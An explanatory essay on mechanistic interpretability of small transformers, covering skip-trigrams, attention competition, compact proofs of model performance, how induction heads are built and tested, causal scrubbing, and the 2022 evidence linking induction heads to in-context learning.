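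A single expanded OV circuit has about 2.5 billion entries. A model with 12 heads has 12 OV circuits, 12 QK circuits and the direct path, so path expansion turns fewer than 80 million weights into 25 tables with about 62 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues called the model a "compressed Chinese room", after John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. They compared the expanded tables to a giant pile of cards and hoped that some decomposition of the matrices would summarise them, but they didn't have one.

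They claim that the tables are a complete and readable description of what the model does, and that the only remaining problem is the tables' size. Later work has cast doubt on both claims.

### Competition for attention

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued in 2023 that a one-layer model is not equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams. A head's attention weights sum to one, so when it attends more to one token it must attend less to the others. An earlier token's contribution therefore depends on which other tokens are present, and a list of skip-trigrams doesn't capture that dependence.

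He gave an example with four possible strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The task is to predict the last letter from the first three. If skip-trigrams simply add up, each earlier letter contributes a fixed amount in favour of T over F. These amounts are a, b, c and d for the matching letters, with anything Q contributes included in a and b. Getting all four strings right requires a + c and b + d to be positive, and a + d and b + c to be negative. But each pair of sums adds up to a + b + c + d, which cannot be both positive and negative.

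One attention layer with two heads can do it. At Q, the first head attends almost entirely to B if B is present, and writes nothing. If B is absent, the head attends to C or D, and writes T for C and F for D. The second head does the same with A in place of B, except that it writes F for C and T for D. B's only role in the first head is to draw attention away from C and D. Someone who looked up B in the OV circuit would see that it produces no output and might conclude that it didn't matter.

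Elhage and colleagues had mentioned in a footnote that the softmax depends on all the source tokens, but had not pursued the implications. One of them replied to Shlegeris that skip-trigrams were meant as a way of talking about pairs of entries in the two circuits, and that he was describing competition between skip-trigrams. On that reading, the tables are still a complete description, since all the scores in the example come from the QK circuit. That seems right, but it means that one cannot predict what a skip-trigram will do in a given text from its own table entries alone. Shlegeris also suspected that competition could matter in ordinary text. He suggested that a head that promotes related nouns in news articles might have no effect in computer code, because there it would attend to programming keywords and write nothing.

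There is now evidence of this in a trained language model. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) studied the attention heads of GPT-2 small. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal vectors as a few active features from a large dictionary, and tried to predict when each feature in a head's output would be active. Their simplest rules are skip-trigrams with a feature in place of the predicted token. For instance, one feature in the first layer is active at "then" if "If" came earlier.

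About 100 such rules were enough to describe most features well, though the rules worked less well in higher layers. This is fairly encouraging for skip-trigrams, but the test was lenient. Friedman and colleagues tested whether the rules could separate the texts that activated a feature most strongly from random texts that did not activate it at all, and they acknowledge that few of the random texts would have closely resembled the activating ones.

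They also found what they call absence rules in over a quarter of first-layer features. One feature normally becomes active at the end of a web address, when "com" attends to an earlier "://", but the presence of the word "twitter" suppresses it. "twitter" has almost no direct effect on the feature (a score of −0.007, against 0.119 for "://"), but its attention score is higher (0.097 against 0.079). The word works the same way as B in Shlegeris's example. To check that distractors like this one cause the suppression, Friedman and colleagues inserted one to four copies of a distracting word at the start of texts that contained a feature's usual pattern. The feature's average activation fell further with each copy.

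Such distractors occurred in 5% to 25% of the texts that contained the relevant pattern, so skip-trigrams are a decent approximation for much ordinary text, and they fail predictably. A few features also depended on counts. One became more active as the word "games" recurred, which a rule about whether a word is present cannot capture. Friedman and colleagues add that circuit-tracing methods for larger models generally took the observed attention pattern as given, so those methods do not explain competition from distractors either.

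### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure how much understanding the tables provide. If researchers understand how a model works, they should be able to prove, without trying every input, that it performs well. A better understanding should allow a shorter proof, or one that guarantees higher accuracy.

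Researchers trained 151 one-layer attention-only transformers, differing only in their random initialization, to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. Each model had a single head and a 32-dimensional residual stream, and they averaged 99.92% accuracy. Path expansion gave a simple account of how the models work. The QK circuit gives larger numbers more attention, whatever the current token is, and the OV circuit copies the number that gets the attention. The direct path contributes almost nothing.

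This algorithm depends on numbers competing for attention. Each increase of 1 in value multiplies a number's attention by about 3.4. For the sequence 5, 40, 41, 5, the head gives about 77% of its attention to 41 and most of the rest to 40. If the first number is 60 instead of 5, practically all the attention goes to 60, even though the QK entry for 41 is the same in both cases.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, each of which computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a model's weights. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in that computation. Wherever a strategy leaves part of the model unexplained, it has to assume that this part behaves as badly as it possibly could. They also estimated how many free parameters each strategy leaves unexplained. These are some of their results, averaged over the 151 models:

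| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Separate the paths, then check each by brute force ("cubic") | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also use the account of what the circuits do ("sub-cubic") | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, with a cruder worst-case estimate | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified QK circuit | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

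The cubic proof comes closest to the understanding that Elhage and colleagues claimed, which is having the expanded tables and knowing how they fit together. It also uses a property of the softmax to show that if the model is right on certain simpler sequences, made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it must be right on the full sequence too. The proof is about four million times shorter than trying every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Path expansion therefore provides a lot of understanding of a model this small, even if nobody summarises the tables.

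These models proved much harder to summarise. The sub-cubic proof relies on the plain-English account, that the head attends to large numbers and copies them. It is only about 16 times shorter than the cubic proof, and the accuracy it guarantees drops to 70%. The models do get 99.92% of sequences right by roughly this method, but the account leaves out many small deviations, and a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all favour the wrong answer at once.

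The QK circuit shows the difficulty. It is very nearly one-dimensional, with a main component about 620 times as strong as the next, so approximating the whole circuit by that component causes little error. But the circuit is a product of several matrices, and when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, the worst-case errors compounded until the proof guaranteed nothing useful. The actual errors mostly don't compound this way, but Gross and colleagues could not explain why without multiplying out the full matrices. They suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists.

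They had similar trouble with copying. The OV circuit in these models plainly copies, except for the smallest numbers, which are the maximum of the four in only about 0.01% of sequences. But they couldn't find a proof of this that was much shorter than computing and checking the entire table. That is easy enough for a table with 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, but one of the tables in the language models that Elhage and colleagues studied has about 600,000 times as many.

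## How induction heads work in two-layer models

Every head in a one-layer model reads only token embeddings. A second attention layer adds 12 more heads, which read a residual stream that also contains the output of the first 12. If the new heads did not use that output, the model would only gain more skip-trigrams. Elhage and colleagues use the term composition for cases where a later head uses what an earlier head wrote. They found that small two-layer models seem to use composition mainly to build induction heads.

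### Q-, K- and V-composition

An attention head computes queries, keys and values with separate matrices, so an earlier head's output can affect a later head in three ways. Q-composition changes the later head's queries, K-composition changes its keys, and V-composition changes its values.

A head's attention scores depend only on its queries and keys, so only Q- and K-composition can change where it attends. V-composition changes the information the head moves between positions.

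Multiplying out an attention score makes this concrete. Let e_i be the token embedding at position i, and suppose that one first-layer head always attends to the previous token and that no other first-layer head matters. After the first layer, the vector at position i is e_i + W_OV e_(i−1), where W_OV belongs to the first-layer head. A second-layer head at position i scores position j by putting the two positions' vectors on either side of its own matrix W_QK. The product has four terms:

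| Term | What it compares | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| e_iᵀ W_QK e_j | the current token and the source token | none |
| e_iᵀ W_QK W_OV e_(j−1) | the current token and the token before the source | K |
| (W_OV e_(i−1))ᵀ W_QK e_j | the token before the current one and the source token | Q |
| (W_OV e_(i−1))ᵀ W_QK W_OV e_(j−1) | the two preceding tokens | Q and K |

A one-layer model has only the top row. With 12 heads in the first layer, the query side and the key side each have 13 options, so the score of each second-layer head has 169 terms.

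V-composition is simpler. Suppose a second-layer head at position 10 gives 0.9 of its attention to position 6, where a first-layer head gave 0.8 of its attention to position 3. The pair moves information from position 3 to position 10 with a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. With the attention patterns frozen, the pair has its own attention pattern, the product of the two patterns, and its own OV matrix, the product of the two OV matrices. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 144 of them, and a model with the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 has 9,504, counting only those made from two heads. Elhage and colleagues speculated that virtual heads might matter much more in large models, where they could, for example, attend to the subject of the previous clause.

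### Building an induction head

An induction head continues the pattern "A B ... A" with B. For example, given the text "Mira Lund opened the letter before lunch. Then Mira", the model should predict "Lund". This text has ten tokens if each word and the full stop count as one token each.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. In the text "Mira Lund", it attends from "Lund" to "Mira" and adds a vector at "Lund" that encodes "the previous token was Mira". The head can write this vector into dimensions of the residual stream that the token embeddings hardly use, so the position encodes the current token and the previous one separately.

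In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at the final "Mira" from that token's embedding. It computes its keys from the previous-token head's output, so each key encodes the token before its position. The query for "Mira" therefore matches the key at "Lund". This is the K-composition term in the table.

Suppose that the match scores 5 and the other nine positions score 0. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, so "Lund" receives

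e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9 × e⁰) = 148.4 / 157.4 ≈ 0.94

or about 94% of the attention, and every other position gets 0.6%. The OV circuit then copies the token that the head attends to. If full attention to "Lund" would raise its logit by 4, the head raises it by about 3.8, which multiplies the odds of "Lund" by 43 if the other logits stay the same.

In a longer text, the match has to be stronger to get the same share of attention. With 1,000 positions, a score of 5 would get only 13% of the attention, and reaching 94% again would take a score of about 9.7.

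If there is no earlier "Mira", the head's attention has to go somewhere harmless. The models that Elhage and colleagues trained had a special token at the start of every text, and the induction heads attended to it when they found no match, with almost no effect on the output. Suppose this token replaces one of the zeros and always scores 3. Without a match, it gets 69% of the attention. With a match scoring 5, the match gets 84% and the token's share drops to 11%.

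The same procedure works for names other than Mira Lund. The matrix that compares queries with keys has to give a high score whenever the two tokens are the same, and the OV circuit has to copy whatever token it gets. One pair of heads can therefore continue a name that never occurred in training.

The simple version has no rule for choosing among several matches. If "Mira" had occurred twice before, followed once by "Lund" and once by "Berg", both positions would score 5 and the head would split its attention between them. A different version could prefer the latest match. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformers, notes that the task has several variants, each with a slightly different solution.

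The other way to build an induction head uses Q-composition. A first-layer head at the second "Mira" attends to the first one and copies its position. The second-layer head uses this position in its query to attend one token later, to "Lund". The tutorial *Induction heads* points out that this is impossible in models that keep positional information out of the residual stream, as the toy models do, unless they somehow recompute it. According to the tutorial, there was no known evidence that models do so.

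### Why one ordinary layer cannot do it

In a one-layer model, the attention score from "Mira" to "Lund" depends only on those two tokens and their positions. The score is therefore the same whether the word before "Lund" was "Mira" or "Otto", but an induction head should attend to "Lund" only if that word was "Mira".

Extra heads don't solve this. "Mira Lund Otto Berg Mira" should continue with "Lund", and "Mira Berg Otto Lund Mira" with "Berg", but both texts contain the same tokens, so a one-layer model without position signals must make the same prediction for both. Position signals help only a little. A head could attend to the second position whenever the current token is "Mira", which gives the right answer for these two texts but the wrong one for "Otto Berg Mira Lund Mira".

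Sanford and colleagues turned this limitation into a theorem. In their version of the task, the model must output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none. They prove that a one-layer transformer can do this for texts of length n only if

h × m × p = Ω(n)

where h is the number of heads, m the embedding dimension and p the number of bits of precision. The symbol Ω(n) means that the product has to grow at least in proportion to n. With two layers, h and m can stay constant while p grows in proportion to the logarithm of n, as long as the vocabulary has no more than n tokens. The gap between n and log n is what makes the one-layer model exponentially larger.

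The proof imagines two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a string of k bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. Only Alice can send a message, and she doesn't know which bit Bob wants, so in general she has to send at least k bits. Now they use a one-layer transformer that solves the induction task. They write a text in which Alice's bits alternate with symbols chosen by Bob. He puts "?" before the bit he wants and 0 before each of the others, and the text ends with another "?". If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the third, the text is

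0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?

At the final "?", the transformer has to output whatever followed the earlier "?", which is the bit that Bob wants.

In a one-layer model, the key and value at each of Alice's bits depend only on that bit and its position, so Alice can add up her bits' contributions to each head without knowing what Bob wrote. For each head, she sends Bob a weighted average of value vectors, which is m numbers, and the total weight, which is one more. Her message is roughly h × m × p bits over all heads. Bob adds the contributions of his own symbols and computes the answer. Since the message must contain at least k bits, h × m × p has to grow with k, and so with the length of the text. The argument doesn't apply to two layers because the first layer can combine Bob's "?" with the bit after it before the second layer does its comparison.

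This theorem rules out one-layer transformers in which the product of heads, dimension and precision grows more slowly than the text. *The Transformer Cookbook* restates it in terms of "size", which is right only if size means that product rather than the number of parameters. The theorem also doesn't give a cutoff for a particular model, because it concerns growth. A one-layer model with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has a product of 147,456, while GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, so the bound alone doesn't prove that such a model must fail on texts of that length. Sanford and colleagues also cite experiments in which other researchers struggled to train one-layer transformers on a version of the task but succeeded with two layers, which is closer to what happened in Anthropic's models.

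A one-layer model with ordinary attention can't form induction heads because each token's key contains no information about the token before it. Mixing each key with the previous token's key supplies that information. Anthropic's researchers used this "smeared key" design in 2022 to test what induction heads contribute.

### The evidence from 2021

Elhage and colleagues took one two-layer model apart to see whether it used this mechanism. They began by measuring how strongly each second-layer head was connected to each first-layer head. For K-composition their score was

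‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where W_OV belongs to the first-layer head and W_QK to the second-layer head. The bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the second-layer head reads from the directions that the first-layer head writes to, the product is large compared with the separate matrices. They subtracted the score that random matrices of the same shape would get, and calculated similar scores for Q- and V-composition.

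The published diagram had a very simple structure, in which the only significant composition was K-composition between one first-layer head and a few second-layer heads. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and somewhat to the current token and the one two back. Most of the other heads seemed to take no part in composition, so one could treat them as more sets of skip-trigrams.

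To see what the connected second-layer heads did, Elhage and colleagues ran the model on the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. They weighted each attention pattern by the length of the value vectors so that attention to the start token, which carries almost no information, would not dominate. The heads often attended to an earlier copy of the token that came next, for example inside the name "Dursley", which the tokenizer splits into pieces.

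Results on a famous paragraph are weak evidence, because the model could have memorised it or could be relying on ordinary facts about which words go together. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* therefore also tested the heads on a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. Skip-trigrams learned from real text don't help predict such a sequence. The heads still attended to the token after the previous copy of the current one, as the theory predicts. This is the most convincing of the 2021 tests, though it establishes only the heads' behaviour, not the mechanism behind it.

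Elhage and colleagues tested the mechanism using eigenvalues, which they had also used to detect copying in one-layer models. If the theory is right, an induction head's OV circuit should copy tokens and its K-composition term should match tokens with themselves, so both matrices should have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads scored at the extreme positive end on both measures. Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads for their strong K-composition, but they argued that the test was not circular, because a strong connection could just as well have had negative eigenvalues. That seems right, though the eigenvalue test has the same weakness here as in one-layer models.

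Their last check concerned V-composition. No single virtual head looked important, but 144 small effects could add up. A virtual head has no activation of its own to delete, since it exists only when one multiplies out the equations, so they removed the virtual heads indirectly:

1. Run the model normally and record every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns fixed. Save each head's output but add nothing to the residual stream. The loss now reflects only the direct path from each token to the logits.
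3. Run it a third time with the same patterns, and add the outputs saved in step 2. The loss now reflects the direct path and the individual heads, because no head has read another's output.

V-composition's contribution is the difference between the loss in step 3 and the loss of the intact model, and it was "pretty small". Individual heads in the second layer mattered more than those in the first. The experiment can't measure Q- or K-composition, because the recorded attention patterns already include their effects.

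### The 2023 correction

In February 2023, Chris Olah added a correction to the paper by Elhage and colleagues. The composition diagram was wrong because of a bug in a software library the team had written to speed up calculations with large matrices. The library swapped the order of a product, the same shortcut that makes eigenvalues quick to compute, but swapping can change the Frobenius norm. For example, take

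A = [1 0; 0 0] and B = [0 1; 0 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. AB has one entry equal to 1, so its norm is 1, while BA is all zeros. Both products have only zero eigenvalues.

The faulty score happened to be high when a later head's query used the same part of the residual stream that an earlier head had moved information into. This relationship is quite specific to induction, where it holds between an induction head and a previous-token head, so the diagram highlighted that pair and filtered out most other composition.

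The corrected diagram showed that K-composition with the previous-token head was as important as before, but that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The model therefore did not have a single, simple connection to explain, as had been claimed. The bug affected only that diagram, and the results of the tests with random tokens, eigenvalues and ablation still hold. One author has since said that the team misunderstood the induction heads in this model, which they had chosen because it looked like the simplest example of composition they could find. The bug therefore also affected which model they presented as a typical, simple case of the mechanism.

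The composition score has problems even when the software calculates it correctly. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira computed it for a publicly available two-layer attention-only model in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026). They identified two previous-token heads, and only one had a high score with the strongest induction head; the other's score was low. Many unrelated pairs of heads also had fairly high scores.

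They attribute this to how the score weights directions. If a head's matrices have very large values along a few directions, those directions dominate the result, even when the two heads share many others. Their alternative ignores the size of the weights and measures only how much the two heads' subspaces overlap. For example, if two 64-dimensional subspaces shared ten perpendicular directions and were otherwise at right angles, this measure would equal ten. By this measure, both previous-token heads had a strong connection to the induction head, and all other pairs scored low. This fits the theory better, but both measures use only the weights, so researchers have to intervene on a connection to find out how much it matters for the model's predictions.

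### Replacing heads with simple rules

Researchers at Redwood Research ran such interventions on models they had trained themselves. Adam Scherlis reported in 2022 that induction heads reliably appeared in their two-layer attention-only models, with previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, often one of each. The heads were therefore not peculiar to one company's training runs.

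They then replaced the attention scores of individual heads with idealised versions that followed simple rules. Removing a head increases the loss, and they measured how much of that increase each rule eliminated. Making the previous-token head always attend to exactly the previous token eliminated 99%. For the induction head, a rule that attends to the first token of the text and to exact matches of the "A B ... A" kind eliminated about 65%. Letting the rule also match longer patterns, "A B C ... A B", eliminated another 10%.

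The previous-token head's name thus describes almost all of its effect on the loss. The induction head's name is less complete, since about a quarter of the head's benefit was still missing after the improvement. Some of the missing part may involve similar rather than identical tokens. Scherlis noted that the head's OV circuit copied tokens somewhat inexactly, so attending to a word could also promote words with related meanings.

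These experiments tested rules for where the heads attend, but did not show whether the induction head produces its attention pattern the way Elhage and colleagues described.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* presents a method for testing that kind of claim. An explanation of a network implies which internal values should not matter. If the explanation is right, replacing those values with values from a different input should not change the network's behaviour. Researchers make the replacements and measure how much performance drops.

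*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies causal scrubbing to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, including one previous-token head and two induction heads. It evaluates the model on web text, at tokens after which a simple induction rule usually predicts better than bigram statistics. The model's loss there was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads were given an unrelated text. An explanation's score is the percentage of this 0.053 increase that is avoided when only what the explanation treats as irrelevant is replaced.

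The simple account of induction makes three claims about the second-layer head. Its queries and its values come directly from the token embeddings, and its keys come only from what the previous-token head copied from the preceding token. Redwood's researchers tested each claim separately and then all of them together, and refined the account when it did badly:

| Account of the induction heads' inputs | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
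|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also allow other first-layer heads, with attention that ignores the context | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also use the real attention of the previous-token and same-token heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead, treat same-token heads as attending to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
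| Also allow for the previous-token head's exceptions | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

In every row, the combined figure is within about two points of the product of the other three. For the simple account, that product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. So the combined figure is low because the errors in all three parts compound, and the largest error is in the queries.

This is because many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token. At "Mira", such a head adds a transformed copy of "Mira" to the residual stream, and the induction head learns to use this copy along with the original embedding. Some first-layer heads also attend to every earlier occurrence of the current token. Since a first-layer head reads only embeddings, attending to five copies of "Democratic" has the same effect as attending to one. The fifth account in the table could therefore treat these heads as attending only to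 the current token.

The last account adds details about the previous-token head. In "I've", where the tokenizer splits the apostrophe into two tokens, the head skips both and attends from "ve" to "I". It also behaves unusually after "a" and "an", and at "to" and full stops. Sorting positions into typical and atypical raised the total from 86% to 89%. The fourth account scores a little higher, at 91%, but explains less because it lets several heads run as they are.

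The 35% figure shows that the inputs treated as irrelevant in the simple account do matter, but it doesn't measure the simple mechanism's share of the head's effect. Causal scrubbing replaces those inputs with inputs from another text, which can push the head toward wrong predictions. If first-layer heads normally add a second copy of "Mira" to the query, the replacement might add a copy of "bicycle" instead, and the head will then partly attend to what followed "bicycle". Deleting the inputs might have done more or less damage than replacing them.

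This also explains how 35% can be compatible with the 65% from the earlier experiment. Scherlis and his colleagues tested a description of where the head attends, leaving its values and output unchanged. The causal scrubbing experiment tested an account of how the head computes its queries, keys and values. That account can leave out a lot even when the description of where the head attends is fairly good.

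### A stricter measure, and a head that parrots

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, also at Redwood, repeated the exercise on what appears to be the same model and got even lower numbers. They measured the absolute change in loss at every token instead of a selected subset. If a simplified model does 0.1 worse on one token and 0.1 better on another, this measure counts both as errors, even though the average loss is unchanged.

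By this standard, the simple account explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect. Allowing for first-layer heads that attend to the current token raised this to 48.6%, and allowing matches over a window of three tokens raised it to 55.2%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then looked at individual tokens where their account still failed. The simplified model was often worse at predicting tokens that had appeared earlier, such as "Newport", even when no induction pattern preceded them.

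They concluded that one of the two induction heads also does what they call parroting. It attends to earlier tokens that tend to recur in ordinary text, whatever the current token is, and raises their logits. Heads in one-layer models copy tokens in much the same way, and the same OV circuit can serve both induction and parroting. Once they allowed for parroting, their account explained 73.5% of the effect, which left over a quarter unexplained even in a model with 16 attention heads and no MLP layers.

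One researcher who co-wrote the 2021 paper has objected to people citing Redwood's results as evidence against it. The paper called K-composition with a previous-token head the "minimal way to create an induction head" and mentioned that heads in other models match more than one token. It also presented induction heads as a kind of copying head, so some general copying should not be a surprise. In this researcher's view, Redwood refined the description of what the heads do rather than discovering that they do many unrelated things. Redwood's researchers were not very surprised by the results either. When they asked some of Anthropic's researchers to guess how the simple account would score, the guesses were roughly right.

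This is a fair defence of the idea that induction heads exist and mostly do induction, since longer matches and parroting are both closely related to the original behaviour. It is a weaker defence of the circuit diagram, because the simple account has no Q-composition and did worst on the queries in the causal scrubbing experiments. The people who knew these models best expected the diagram to be incomplete, but the original paper gave readers little idea of how much was missing.

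The induction heads in a two-layer model took information from half a dozen earlier heads, which complicates comparisons with larger models. If an induction head in a large model does the same, scale or MLP layers need not be the cause. Researchers could confidently carry over to larger models a way of recognising an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens, and the expectation that a previous-token head would supply part of its keys.

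## The 2022 test on models up to 13 billion parameters

In March 2022, Anthropic's researchers published the first public test of whether their findings about attention-only models also hold in ordinary ones. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most of the in-context learning in large transformers. They measured in-context learning as the fall in loss from early tokens to late ones. They had in mind a broad kind of induction, in which a head in a large model might complete "A B ... A" with B even if the two As are only similar, like an English word and its French translation.

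Olsson and colleagues examined 34 models. Twelve had one to six layers, half with MLP layers and half without, and twelve more had the same designs but were trained only on internet books. Six were ordinary language models that Anthropic used in several projects, and they ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. The last four came from an experiment with modified attention. The researchers trained each model once and saved snapshots along the way so they could see when heads formed. In the small models, they also removed heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times.

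### Recognising induction heads by their behaviour

Elhage and colleagues had identified induction heads from their weights, by multiplying the matrices of two heads and checking that the product matched tokens with themselves. This works poorly in a model with MLP layers, because several of them may sit between the previous-token head and the induction head. Each layer can transform the information nonlinearly, so the product of the two heads' matrices doesn't describe the whole path. Olsson and colleagues wrote that they were unable to reverse-engineer induction heads in such models.

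They switched to a definition based on behaviour. They gave each model a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again, and counted a head as an induction head if it did two things:

- Prefix matching: the head attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current one. The score is the average share of attention that this token gets.
- Copying: the head raises the logit of the token it attends to.

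Researchers can apply this test to a model of any size. In the small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that both scores agreed well with the older measures based on weights. They reported no such comparison for the full-scale models.

The new definition does not specify how a head works. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 work the other way, through Q-composition. A head can therefore pass both tests without using the circuit found in the two-layer models.

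### The phase change

To measure in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues took the loss at the 500th token of a text, subtracted the loss at the 50th, and averaged over many texts. The result is negative if the model predicts the later token better, but they usually quoted the absolute value. This was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) early in training, then rose abruptly to about 0.4. A gap of 0.15 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability about 16% higher at position 500 than at position 50, and a gap of 0.4 nats means about 49% higher.

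Olsson and colleagues called this jump a phase change. They placed it between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training in large models, perhaps 1–2% of the way through, and at about 1–3 billion tokens in small ones. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump there, which Chris Olah had first noticed in a two-layer model. One-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning.

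Individual predictions changed as expected if induction heads were responsible. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models became much better at completing "Dursley" after it had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

The coincidence in timing is much better established for small models than for full-scale ones. Olsson and colleagues had 200 snapshots of each small model, one about every 50 million tokens. They had 14 or 15 of each full-scale model, with the number of training steps doubling from one to the next. In four of the six full-scale models, the relevant snapshots fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one lies inside the window, and two developments a billion tokens apart could still look simultaneous.

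The training schedule is another possible confound. In the small models, the learning rate increased until 1.5 billion tokens, which is within the window of their phase change. But the one-layer models followed the same schedule without a phase change, so the schedule alone can't explain it.

Even if induction heads formed exactly when in-context learning improved, both changes could have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggested that models might be learning at this point to combine layers in general, which would make both induction heads and other mechanisms possible. They also warned that the mechanism behind in-context learning could change later in training while the score stayed the same.

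After the phase change, the score was also nearly constant across sizes, at about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage over small ones in the first ten tokens, which the score leaves out because it starts at the 50th token. A mechanism could therefore explain the whole score without explaining anything that large models can do with context but small ones can't.

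### Smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues next changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. In the "smeared key" design, which lets even a one-layer model have them, each head mixes a token's key with the key before it:

new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Here k_j is the ordinary key at position j, α is a number the head learns in training, and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. In "Mira Lund ... Mira", suppose the query at the final "Mira" scores 10 against the ordinary key for "Mira" and 0 against all others. If σ(α) is 0.1, the new key at the first "Mira" scores 1 and the one at "Lund" scores 9. The head can now attend to "Lund" without information from an earlier layer.

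If induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it earlier. If induction heads are only one of several important mechanisms, some of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. Olsson and colleagues found that the one-layer model acquired in-context learning and that the two-layer model acquired it earlier than a two-layer model without smeared keys.

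Barez and colleagues think timing alone does not show that induction heads cause the improvement, and they describe the smeared-key experiment as the test of that causal claim. The experiment also weakens the common-cause explanation, at least for small models. A one-layer model cannot combine heads from different layers, so the jump does not require a general ability to do so. However, smeared keys could help any head that benefits from knowing what came before a token. Olsson and colleagues presented smeared-key models with only one and two layers, and rated the result as weak evidence about large models.

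### Removing heads

The researchers' best evidence came from ablation. They set one head's output to zero and measured the change in the in-context learning score, while keeping every later head's attention pattern the same as in the intact model. Because the patterns are fixed, an induction head still attends to its target when a previous-token head is removed, so the method attributes most of the two heads' combined effect to the induction head.

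In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most other heads increased measured in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues' explanation was that a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or earlier text, so if damage makes it worse at using general knowledge, the earlier text can help more.

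Ablation is easy to interpret in attention-only models because contributions to the logits nearly add up. It also helps that the direct path can't use earlier tokens, so all in-context learning must come from the heads. MLP layers make the effect of removing a head harder to interpret. An MLP neuron might use information from two heads but work well enough with either, so removing just one would hide its importance. Removing a head with no role in in-context learning might also shift a neuron's input and break something else.

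Olsson and colleagues listed three results as unexplained. In the four-layer model with MLPs, the effects were less concentrated in a few heads than in other models. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head changed the score in the opposite direction to removing the others. Even the six-layer attention-only model had a head that was not an induction head but whose removal looked much like undoing the phase change.

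Later work showed that removing one head at a time can be misleading even in models without MLPs. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only model to match images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained two characters with randomly assigned labels, and the model had to label a third character of the same class as one of them. Several induction heads formed. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other had almost no effect. But the model could reach 98% accuracy with only the strongest head left in that layer, and it did about as well when only the strongest was removed.

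Someone who removed only one head at a time might have concluded that none of these heads mattered much. This kind of redundancy makes heads look less important than they are, so it makes small effects hard to interpret in models with more heads but doesn't cast doubt on the large effects that Olsson and colleagues found in attention-only models.

Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from the full-scale models, because doing so would have taken too much compute. They estimated that the compute needed for a full set of ablations grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33. A model with 13 billion parameters would therefore need roughly 10,000 times as much compute as one with 13 million.

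### Heads that translate and match patterns

In the largest model, which has 40 layers, Olsson and colleagues instead looked for induction heads that do more than repeat text. They presented three, all of which attended to the right token on repeated random sequences. One mostly copied names and phrases literally.

Another head, in layer 7, helped with translation. Given an English sentence followed by its French translation, it attended to the English word that should be translated next, skipping back and forth where the word order differed. It had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20. It did not always raise the logit of the right translation directly, and Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers had to process its output.

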